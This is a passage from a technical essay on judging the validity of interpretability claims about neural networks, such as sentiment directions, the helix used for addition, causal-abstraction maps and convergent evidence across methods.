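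Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a simple logical operation, such as "A and B", that agreed with its activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and tried to match them to the network. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. Interchange interventions can therefore support incompatible claims about a network's algorithm equally well.

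A minimality test would probably rule out some of the 85 circuits, since adding a neuron that does nothing leaves a perfect circuit perfect. But it wouldn't distinguish between the two algorithms. Méloux and colleagues report that they couldn't use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an alternative.

Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks trained on simple tasks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four operations. A language model is much larger and also performs many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it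 lets people predict and control what the network does. That may be enough for a retailer, but it doesn't justify an engineer's claim to have found the algorithm the model follows.

### Paying for complexity in bits

The demand for a simple description needs a way to compare simplicity with accuracy. The minimum description length principle measures both in bits. Suppose Alice knows the sentiment labels for a set of reviews, while Bob has only the activations. Alice can send Bob a probe, followed by whatever information he needs to correct its predictions. The total cost is

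L = bits to specify the probe + the sum of −log₂ P(correct label | activation) over all reviews.

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, that label costs one bit. At 0.9, it costs about 0.15.

Suppose a probe with one direction takes 60 bits to specify, and encoding the labels of 1,000 reviews with it takes another 300. Adding a second direction, which helps with sarcasm, raises the first number to 110 and lowers the second to 280. The total rises from 360 to 390 bits, so the second direction isn't worth including. This result depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 reviews and the same quality of fit, the second direction lowers the total from 3,060 to 2,910 bits, which justifies including it.

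*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applied the principle to probes. In the online version of the method, Alice sends a first batch of labels without help from a probe, and she and Bob train identical probes on it. She uses her probe to encode the next batch in fewer bits, then they both retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process. Alice never has to send the probe itself, because Bob trains the same one. If a probe can learn a pattern from few examples, it starts saving bits early.

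They tested this on ELMo, an older language model, with real parts of speech and with random tags like those in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. In the next layer, accuracy was modestly lower on the random tags, at 91.9 per cent compared with 97.5, but they took more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

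The number of bits depends on the researcher's choices. The variational version of the method counts more bits the further the probe's weights depart from a prior, which is a set of expectations fixed beforehand. Its result depends strongly on that prior, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A short description can also capture the wrong concept, such as cheerful wording, if that concept is easier to read from the activations than the verdict is.

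### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders are another possible way to find the right units, since they learn their features without labels. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller ones).

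"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, by "stitching" features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction of the activations, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The 768-feature dictionary was incomplete, because 657 features in the 1,536-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in it.

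Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to describe three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per object. Training an autoencoder penalises active features, which favours the nine when the dictionary is large enough to hold them. Similarly, a small dictionary might have separate features for "negative sentiment" and "kettle", while a large one has a single feature for angry kettle reviews. Which dictionary is minimal depends on whether one counts all its features or only those active on a typical review.

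To test whether features can be split into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Splitting a direction also doesn't show that the network's later layers use the parts separately. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

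### Redundant and distributed codes

There is a reasonable case against requiring minimality. A network trained to withstand damage may keep several copies of a concept, and a researcher who must name the smallest sufficient set will leave out copies that the network uses. The leave-one-out test can also miss a concept that is spread across many units without being copied. If 450 units each add 0.001 to the model's accuracy, removing all of them lowers it from 0.95 to 0.50, but every unit fails the test when δ is 0.01. Removing units in groups, and comparing the drop in accuracy with that from random groups of the same size, would reveal their contribution.

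The speaker experiment shows how hard it can be to find the boundaries of a distributed vehicle. Naowarat and colleagues refitted the LEACE subspace to 1,172 people and let it grow within the 768-dimensional activation.

| Dimensions | Speaker recognized inside (%) | Speaker recognized outside (%) | Phone recognized inside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 26.5 |
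| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 69.8 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 |

As expected, each larger subspace captured more about the speaker, but it also captured more about what the person was saying, so no row of the table is an obvious place to stop. A privacy engineer who wants to delete all information about the speaker might accept 500 dimensions, while someone studying how the model represents voices would learn little from a subspace that also contains most of the phones. In such cases, it is better to report the whole table than to choose a single subspace.

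Requiring researchers to find the smallest possible part of the network that carries a concept, or the only one, is therefore too strict. But they should still show that removing each part they name, alone or in a group, has an effect when the parts that might replace it are removed too. They should also look for other copies of the concept, as amnesic probing does by training a new probe after each deletion. If the first new probe still detects sentiment accurately, the researcher has found *a* direction that carries sentiment, and shouldn't call it *the* sentiment direction.

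## Checking that the network's structure fits the claim

Structural plausibility requires that the network could compute and read the representation, and that the arrangement of the representation's states fits the concept. A claim about a sentiment direction can fail this requirement even if the direction predicts sentiment on new reviews, changes the network's replies when a researcher swaps its scores, and contains no idle parts. The claim might require a computation that the network can't perform, or it might describe sentiment as a single scale from furious to delighted when the network arranges it in some other way.

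### What the architecture allows

In a single pass through a network, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a direction in layer 20 can't explain what layer 5 did. A late layer can influence an early one only by helping to choose the next word, which the model then processes from the first layer up. In a model that reads from left to right, such as GPT-2, the activation at one word also can't depend on later words. If a review begins "I bought this kettle in March", the activation at "March" can't reflect a complaint three sentences later, though it might reflect a prediction that one is coming.

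These checks are quick but rule out few claims, and examining the weights is more informative. A later component typically reads the activation by multiplying it by a weight matrix M, so adding αw to the activation changes the component's input by αMw (ignoring the rescaling that many models do between layers). If Mw is zero for every later component, the model can't read the direction, however accurately sentiment can be decoded from it. In real models Mw is rarely exactly zero, so a researcher should compare its size with that of Mr for random vectors r of the same length as w.

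### Weights that match the role

If a researcher says a component has a specific role, its weights should suit that role. Attention heads are convenient to check because separate weights determine which words a head attends to and what it writes as a result. On ordinary examples, the three name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the name they were supposed to copy, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. But these measurements show only what the heads did on those sentences.

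To test copying more directly, Wang and colleagues took the activation h at each name after the first layer's processing and calculated

scores = U · norm(W · h).

W is the matrix that determines what the head writes, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and U converts the result into a score for each possible next word. The calculation simulates a head that attends only to that name. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the five highest-scoring words. All three name movers had copy scores above 95 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads seemed to lower the scores of the names they attended to. With the sign of W reversed, their copy score was 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

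*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified these five heads the same way from their weights alone. It also found the name-copying signature in heads that Wang and colleagues had not labelled, including one with a score of 0.88, and in 31 heads in the larger GPT-2 medium. Those heads may copy names on other kinds of prompt. A copying signature shows that a head can copy names, but not that it does so in a particular task.

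The signature also only partly supports the label "name mover", because a head that copied every kind of word would get the same copy score. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied GPT-2 medium on the name task and a task about coloured objects. It concluded that part of the circuit carries out a more general algorithm for copying from a list of options. "Copies the word it attends to" may therefore be a better description than "moves names".

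When a signature is missing, the researcher may have looked in the wrong kind of component. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They found that the last few multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one word's activation at a time, raised the probability of later years. Someone who examined only the attention heads' outputs could miss this.

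For the sentiment direction, the closest equivalent of the copy score is Uw, which shows which words the direction would promote if no other layer changed its effect. A sentiment direction that shapes replies should promote "thanks" over "sorry" if it is in the last layer, but not necessarily if it is in a middle layer, because later layers may still have to convert the sentiment into words.

### Structural representation

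In what philosophers call structural representation, relations among representations mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map correspond to distances between real towns. Sentiment has some structure that a network could mirror. A lukewarm review lies between an angry one and a delighted one, and "quite good" is closer to "good" than to "awful". If the direction represents degrees of sentiment, its scores should follow the same order. A direction that scored every complaint −2 and all praise 2 would represent only whether a text is positive or negative.

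In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea requires a system to use the match between its internal structure and the world, not just have one. Its later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states that do the representing, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the task. His examples include place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire at particular locations. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these links to plan a route. If nothing in the brain used the links, their match with the layout of the places would not meet Shea's requirement.

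Researchers often compare two networks by checking whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Landau and Keren argue that such a match can show that the networks organize information similarly, but not what their states represent. They also discuss Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that chance similarities become more common as models grow, and that much of the reported agreement between models disappeared after correcting for this.

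For the sentiment direction, the researcher could set a review's score to values typical of one-, two-, three-, four- and five-star reviews. If the model uses the order of the ratings, its replies should move gradually from an apology to warm thanks.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested whether a model uses the arrangement of its number representations. They gave three language models sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and focused on GPT-J, which answered 80.5 per cent of the sums correctly.

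In GPT-J's activations for different numbers, they found patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The main direction of variation also rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They combined these patterns in one formula for the activation at the number a,

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …],

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix fitted to the data. Each period works like a clock face. On the face with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are all seven-tenths of the way round, so the position gives the last digit. The linear term keeps increasing, which stretches the circles into a helix.

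Clock faces are useful for addition because adding numbers means adding angles. On the period-10 face, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72. The number at 72 degrees is 2, the last digit of 12.

To test whether the model used this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number with the activation the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. They repeated this with the full original activation, with its nine main directions of variation (from principal component analysis, or PCA), and with a polynomial of the same size. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

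| Task | Full activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered about 86 per cent of the effect of the full activation, and the polynomial 37 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal relevance, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits every arrangement. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt the model's addition about as much as removing the whole activation. On the last three tasks the helix did worse than the nine main directions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the formula may miss some of the activations' structure.

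These results show that the points on the helix contain the information needed for addition, but not that the model uses them as angles. The replacement experiment would give the same result if the later layers treated the hundred points as unrelated labels and looked up each sum in a table.

Individual neurons provide evidence against a look-up table. The inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons varied periodically with a, b and a + b, most commonly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced those inputs with values from a formula built on these periods, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance. Layers 14 to 18 seem to build a helix for a + b, and the later ones turn it into an answer. The evidence that later layers are sensitive to the geometry is strong, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the claim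 that these layers add by rotation lacks evidence for its most important step.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that science gives us knowledge of the physical world's structure but not of the things that have the structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, so one can give any collection of enough things any structure by choosing the right pairs. Knowing that some relation among the things has a particular structure therefore gives us information only about how many things there are.

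The same trick works on activations. A researcher could take a hundred distinct activations from an untrained network, name them 0 to 99 in any order, and call two of them neighbours if their names differ by one. The neighbour relations among the activations would then exactly match those among the numbers. The helix claim avoids this problem because it concerns positions in activation space, which the researchers did not choose, and because the shuffled version failed.

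Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that early answers required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's, with matching transitions. A series of arguments convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues want interventions to match as well, so that changing part of the system has the effect that the corresponding change would have in the algorithm.

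Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that interventions don't solve the problem if the mapping is unrestricted. They consider an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activation into a new set of coordinates. The researcher swaps one of these coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into an activation, and lets the network continue. Their theorem says that for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map makes every such swap come out as the algorithm predicts, provided that:

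- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, each possible output has activations that lead to it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

Suppose a network computes XOR, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm calculates XOR in the middle and then outputs it. Another calculates AND (whether both inputs are 1) in the middle, then outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and AND is 0. A middle layer of the network has four distinct activations, p, q, r and s, and the researcher can label them to suit either algorithm.

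| Inputs | Activation | Label for XOR | Label for AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | p | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | q | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | r | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | s | 0 | 1 |

If we take the inputs 0, 0 and swap in the middle value from 0, 1, the XOR algorithm predicts that the answer changes to 1. The AND algorithm predicts that it stays 0, because AND is 0 for both pairs. Both algorithms pass this test despite their conflicting predictions, because each is tested with its own map. Under the first labelling, the swap creates the combination "XOR is 1, and everything else is as it was for 0, 0". No real input produces that combination, so the map can assign it to any unused activation that makes the network answer 1. Under the second labelling, the swap leaves p unchanged, and the network answers 0.

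Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on networks that couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because it assumes that the network can do the task. In one experiment, small networks had to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. When the networks had random weights, more than 80 per cent of swaps came out as predicted if the map was complex enough. Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which had to find the right name in a sentence. In untrained models of every size, 100 per cent of swaps came out as predicted. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was almost perfect throughout training.

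In practice, the maps had limits that the theorem doesn't impose. Accuracy for one comparison-task algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every map, apparently because even the complex map wasn't powerful enough. For the name task, accuracy was low on names the map had not seen in training, because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the right one.

### Which maps to allow

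The theorem no longer applies if researchers restrict the map to linear functions, but this restriction assumes that the network stores its information linearly. Without the restriction, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

The best argument for linear maps is that they fit the network's architecture. A later component begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a complicated map may do work that the network never does. Linear maps also behaved more sensibly in the name experiment, where their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress and came close to perfect only when training was complete. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formalize the intuition. They also note that linear maps were sometimes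 more accurate than the network, which suggests that a linear map can learn part of the task too.

The argument against linear representation is that networks compute nonlinear functions, so they don't obviously need to store everything linearly. For example, researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle, which a single line can't capture. The helix that represents numbers rules out the view that every concept is one direction, but is compatible with a weaker version of linearity. Although a number's position on the helix is a nonlinear function of the number, the whole helix lies within a nine-dimensional subspace that a linear map can find.

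Linear maps can also be too permissive. A straight line can separate one corner of a square from the other three, as AND requires, but it can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, as XOR requires. In three dimensions, a flat surface can divide four points in any way, as long as they don't all lie in one plane. The same usually holds for a thousand reviews in a layer with thousands of dimensions, so a linear fit means little until the researcher tests it on new reviews.

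Testing on new inputs doesn't catch every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes linear maps that combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. In the paper's thought experiment, a model has a neuron whose activation depends on whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but the rest of the model doesn't use this neuron. Another direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

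Suppose the gender neuron is 2 for "woman" and −2 for "man", and the verb direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. "The woman" gives (2, −1) and "the man" gives (−2, −1). Replacing the score along the diagonal for "the man" with the one for "the woman" adds (2, 2) to (−2, −1), which gives (0, 1). The model now writes "the man next to the counter *are*", so gender appears to control the verb. The model uses this verb direction all the time, unlike the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

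The model's ordinary output would show that this claim is false, because the model doesn't normally write "the woman are". But a false claim about an intermediate step may agree with everything the model normally writes. *Parasite Features* reports such spurious features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the thought experiment, the weights would show that the claim is false, since the gender neuron has no outgoing connections. Directions in real models are seldom so clearly disconnected, but the researcher can still check whether later components read the part of the direction that distinguishes the inputs.

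One could also require a match at every step. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) call for one map from activations to the algorithm's symbols and another from symbols back to activations. Each component must do what the corresponding step of the algorithm does, and the model must give the same output when the step replaces the component. The steps must also match when chained together, because errors can add up. Ten steps that each fail on 5 per cent of inputs could together fail on as many as half. These tests catch explanations that get only the final answer right. But they don't limit how complicated the maps may be, so a large enough look-up table could still pass on the inputs it covers.

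Even a simple invertible map can change which algorithm a researcher finds. Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits that give the same answer. The first checks whether its first two inputs match, checks whether its last two match, and then compares the results. The second checks the first pair, works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies it to the output. One can calculate the intermediate values of either circuit from those of the other, so if every invertible map is allowed, those values give no reason to prefer one description. Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best approached through generalization and prediction.

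That seems right, and it gives the researcher a practical way to choose a map for sentiment. They can fix the type of map in advance, train it on kettle reviews and test it on toaster reviews. They can also check whether this type of map does better on the real model than on copies with random weights. If a nonlinear map passes both tests, it deserves more trust than a linear map that fails one or both.

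### When "plausible" means "familiar"

People tend to find a structure plausible if they would have used it themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a period of 100 in their fit partly because people count in base 10. This was reasonable, since the pattern was strong in the data and the models learned from human text. But a network could use periods that mean nothing to us, and a researcher who fits only familiar ones won't find them. Palumbo and colleagues don't formally test whether an algorithm is interpretable to humans, because the answer is subjective and depends on the field.

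Kantamneni and Tegmark's preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would add much less accurately by moving along a straight number line, because its linear representation of numbers is too noisy. Yet that might have seemed the most plausible method before anyone had looked. Networks don't always use the clock method either, even for addition on a clock face. Researchers first found small networks that do this by adding angles, and later found others that use a different method, called the pizza algorithm.

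Researchers should reject a claim that breaks a rule of the architecture, such as one that requires a late layer to feed an earlier one within a pass. An unfamiliar structure is a much weaker reason to object. If the model stored annoyance and pleasure in two separate directions instead of on one scale, that would be no reason to doubt the finding, and it might explain how a review can be high in both. Researchers can look for such surprises by comparing the structure they expected with a fit that assumes less, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the nine main directions.

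## Comparing independent methods

Each method for studying the sentiment direction can fail in a different way. A probe can learn politeness instead of sentiment, swapping activations can trigger a dormant pathway, and a flexible map can fit a network that doesn't represent sentiment. If several methods with different weaknesses identify the same direction, a fault in one of them is less likely to explain the result.

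### Many routes to one number

At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that atoms existed. In *Les Atomes* (1913), the physicist Jean Perrin collected more than a dozen ways to calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. They used phenomena such as the jittering of tiny grains in water, the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and the helium that radium gives off. The answers all fell between about 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. If molecules didn't exist, it would be a remarkable coincidence for such different phenomena to give nearly the same number.

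The philosopher William Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent ways of detecting or deriving it agree. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he warns that a result can seem robust when it isn't. A series of mathematical models in biology had all implied that natural selection between groups of animals was rarely important. Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that worked against group selection, so their agreement added little evidence for that conclusion.

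A short calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose 30 per cent of claims like the sentiment claim are true, and a test passes 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. After one pass, the probability that the claim is true is

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

If the claim also passes a second, independent test with the same error rates, the probability becomes

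0.27 × 0.90 / (0.27 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.20) = 0.243 / 0.271 ≈ 0.90.

But if the second test always gives the same result as the first, errors included, the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.66. Most real pairs of tests fall between these extremes. For example, if the second test passes 90 per cent of true claims, but also passes 60 per cent of the false claims that got through the first, the probability is about 0.74.

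Two tests are independent in this sense if, whether a claim is true or false, passing one test doesn't make it more likely to pass the other. Tests of a true claim should often agree, so agreement alone doesn't mean the tests depend on each other.

### Which methods share assumptions

Mechanistic Validity calls for two methods that come from different families of evidence and share no major assumption. The first four pairs below follow its reasoning, and the last two are common in work on directions.

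| Pair of methods | Independent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping activations and examining the weights | Mostly | Swapping depends on the inputs chosen, while the weights are the same for every input. |
| A gradient-based score and a linear probe | Mostly | The score measures influence on the output, while the probe learns from human labels. |
| Setting a component to zero and setting it to its average | No | Both remove the component and can set off the same backups. |
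| Swapping whole activations and swapping them along one path | No | The second is a refinement of the first. |
| Two gradient-based scores | No | Both use slopes to estimate the effect of a large change. |
| A probe and the features that lie closest to its direction | No | The second method starts from the first one's answer. |

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of a planned swap gives a quick estimate of the swap's effect. Suppose a later unit responds to the sentiment score only when the score exceeds 5, and a review scores 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so every method that relies on it will rate the sentiment direction as irrelevant, even though swapping in a score of 6 would change the output.

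Some methods avoid this by averaging the slope along a path from one input's activations to another's. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two such methods and points out that both score each connection along that path, but the network no longer follows the path once a researcher replaces the activations of the connections left out of the circuit. Because the methods share this weakness, their agreement doesn't rule out errors caused by it.

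Agreement between the last pair in the table is not independent confirmation. If the probe learned politeness, the sparse autoencoder feature closest to its direction will probably track politeness too. Steering along the probe's direction is more informative because the reply may not change. It tests whether the model responds to that direction, but it gives no independent evidence about which direction to test.

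Even methods from different families can share data. If a probe and a sparse autoencoder search both use star ratings to decide which reviews count as positive, low ratings given for late deliveries will cause errors in both.

### Crossing concepts with methods

Two measurements of one trait may agree because of how they were taken, so a correlation between them is hard to interpret alone. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Agreement between different methods on the same trait is convergent evidence.

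For the sentiment claim, the second concept could be politeness. The researcher takes 500 reviews and measures both concepts in three ways:

- Probe: the review's score on a probe for the concept.
- Feature: the activity of the sparse autoencoder feature that someone chose for the concept after reading its top texts.
- Swap: how much warmer, or how much more polite, the model's reply to a neutral message becomes when the researcher copies in the review's activation.

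These are the correlations across reviews. All the numbers are invented. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

| | Probe, sentiment | Probe, politeness | Feature, sentiment | Feature, politeness | Swap, sentiment | Swap, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, sentiment | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Probe, politeness | 0.30 | (0.93) | | | | |
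| Feature, sentiment | **0.72** | 0.20 | (0.88) | | | |
| Feature, politeness | 0.18 | **0.66** | 0.28 | (0.85) | | |
| Swap, sentiment | **0.64** | 0.17 | **0.60** | 0.15 | (0.82) | |
| Swap, politeness | 0.16 | **0.58** | 0.14 | **0.55** | 0.25 | (0.80) |

Each bold number is the correlation between two methods' measurements of the same concept. Under Campbell and Fiske's rules, which *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates for a study of workplace ergonomics, these correlations should be substantial and should exceed the correlations between different concepts, whether the methods are the same or different. The reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the matrix. This matrix meets all of these requirements, which supports the claim that the three methods measure sentiment and politeness as separate concepts.

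A method artefact produces a different pattern. Suppose all the probes respond to review length, and each of the other methods has a similar bias of its own.

| Comparison | Matrix above | Method artefact (also invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different methods | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| Different concepts, same method | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.81 |
| Different concepts, different methods | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.23 to 0.31 |

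In the right-hand column, scores depend more on the method used than on the concept they were supposed to measure. A researcher who measured only sentiment would have seen correlations of about 0.3 between methods and might have called them modest support.

Mechanistic Validity reduces the matrix to a single inequality, but its formula and its explanation describe different comparisons. The formula requires two methods to agree more when they measure the same concept than when they measure different concepts. The artefact pattern can pass this test, for example with 0.34 against 0.31. The explanation compares the two methods' agreement about one concept with the correlation between different concepts under a single method. This comparison detects the artefact, because the same pattern fails it badly (0.34 against 0.81).

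*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks of language models' behaviour rank models alike when they target the same concept. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight with technical problems. A shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. Scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were also more closely related than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

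One bias benchmark, scored by accuracy, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. For example, it asks who is strong after saying only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also be bad at noticing that the question has no answer. Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may cover several different things, so weak agreement between bias benchmarks isn't always a measurement fault. A general ability that helps models on most benchmarks could also raise the correlations between benchmarks for different concepts.

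### Measuring how much two answers overlap

When two methods each return a set of components, researchers usually compare the sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. Méloux and colleagues used this measure for their resampled circuits. Mechanistic Validity treats a value above 0.6 as strong agreement and one below 0.3 as weak. Fixed thresholds like these can mislead because the value expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets of k components from a total of n have an index of about k / (2n − k). With 200 connections out of 32,491, that is 0.003, so an index of 0.1 would be far above chance but would still count as weak agreement. With 80 components out of 100, it is 0.67, so two random sets would count as strong agreement. The index is also low when one method finds a small part of what another finds.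 If one set has ten components and all of them appear in a second set of 100, the index is only 0.1.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that a method can achieve perfect overlap between runs by returning the same circuit for every task. Researchers therefore also have to check that the circuit performs the task.

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity. In a 768-dimensional activation space, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far from chance, but the two directions are still 60 degrees apart.

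Comparing two subspaces takes several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of V form one for the other, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀV. A floor and a wall, for example, share the line where they meet, so their first angle is 0 degrees and their second is 90 degrees.

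*Keep It CALM* (2026) averages the squared cosines, which gives 1 for identical subspaces and an average of k/d for random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The floor and the wall score 0.5, less than the 2/3 expected for two random planes in three dimensions. Large subspaces overlap a great deal by chance, so two random 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would score about 0.65. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) instead uses the average cosine and compares it with the values for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same size, which is a safer guide than any fixed threshold.

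Different directions can carry the same concept. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. In two examples, baseball and a policeman, the image and text features seemed to represent the same thing, but their cosine similarities were only 0.58 and 0.50. A researcher should therefore measure the angle between two directions and also compare their scores on the same inputs.

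### Several methods on one concept

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) used five methods to look for a sentiment direction. These included a probe, the difference between the average positive and negative activations, and distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction along which swapping activations between inputs most changes the output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction's cosine with them was at most 0.02. Tigges and colleagues took this to suggest that all five were noisy approximations of a single direction.

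The five methods were not independent, because all of them were fitted to the same short list of adjectives in the same template about a film, and all of them were limited to finding a linear direction in the model's activations. Their agreement shows that the choice of fitting formula matters little. If the adjectives had differed in some other way as well as in sentiment, all five methods could have picked up that difference.

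The directions also had different effects when Tigges and colleagues swapped scores along them in a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. On real film reviews, swaps along the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the model's classification 53.5 per cent of the time. Swaps along the directions from the other four methods reversed it between 12.3 and 17.4 per cent of the time, and swaps along a random direction 0.6 per cent. Distributed alignment search had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the effect of swaps. It is also the kind of search that can find dormant pathways.

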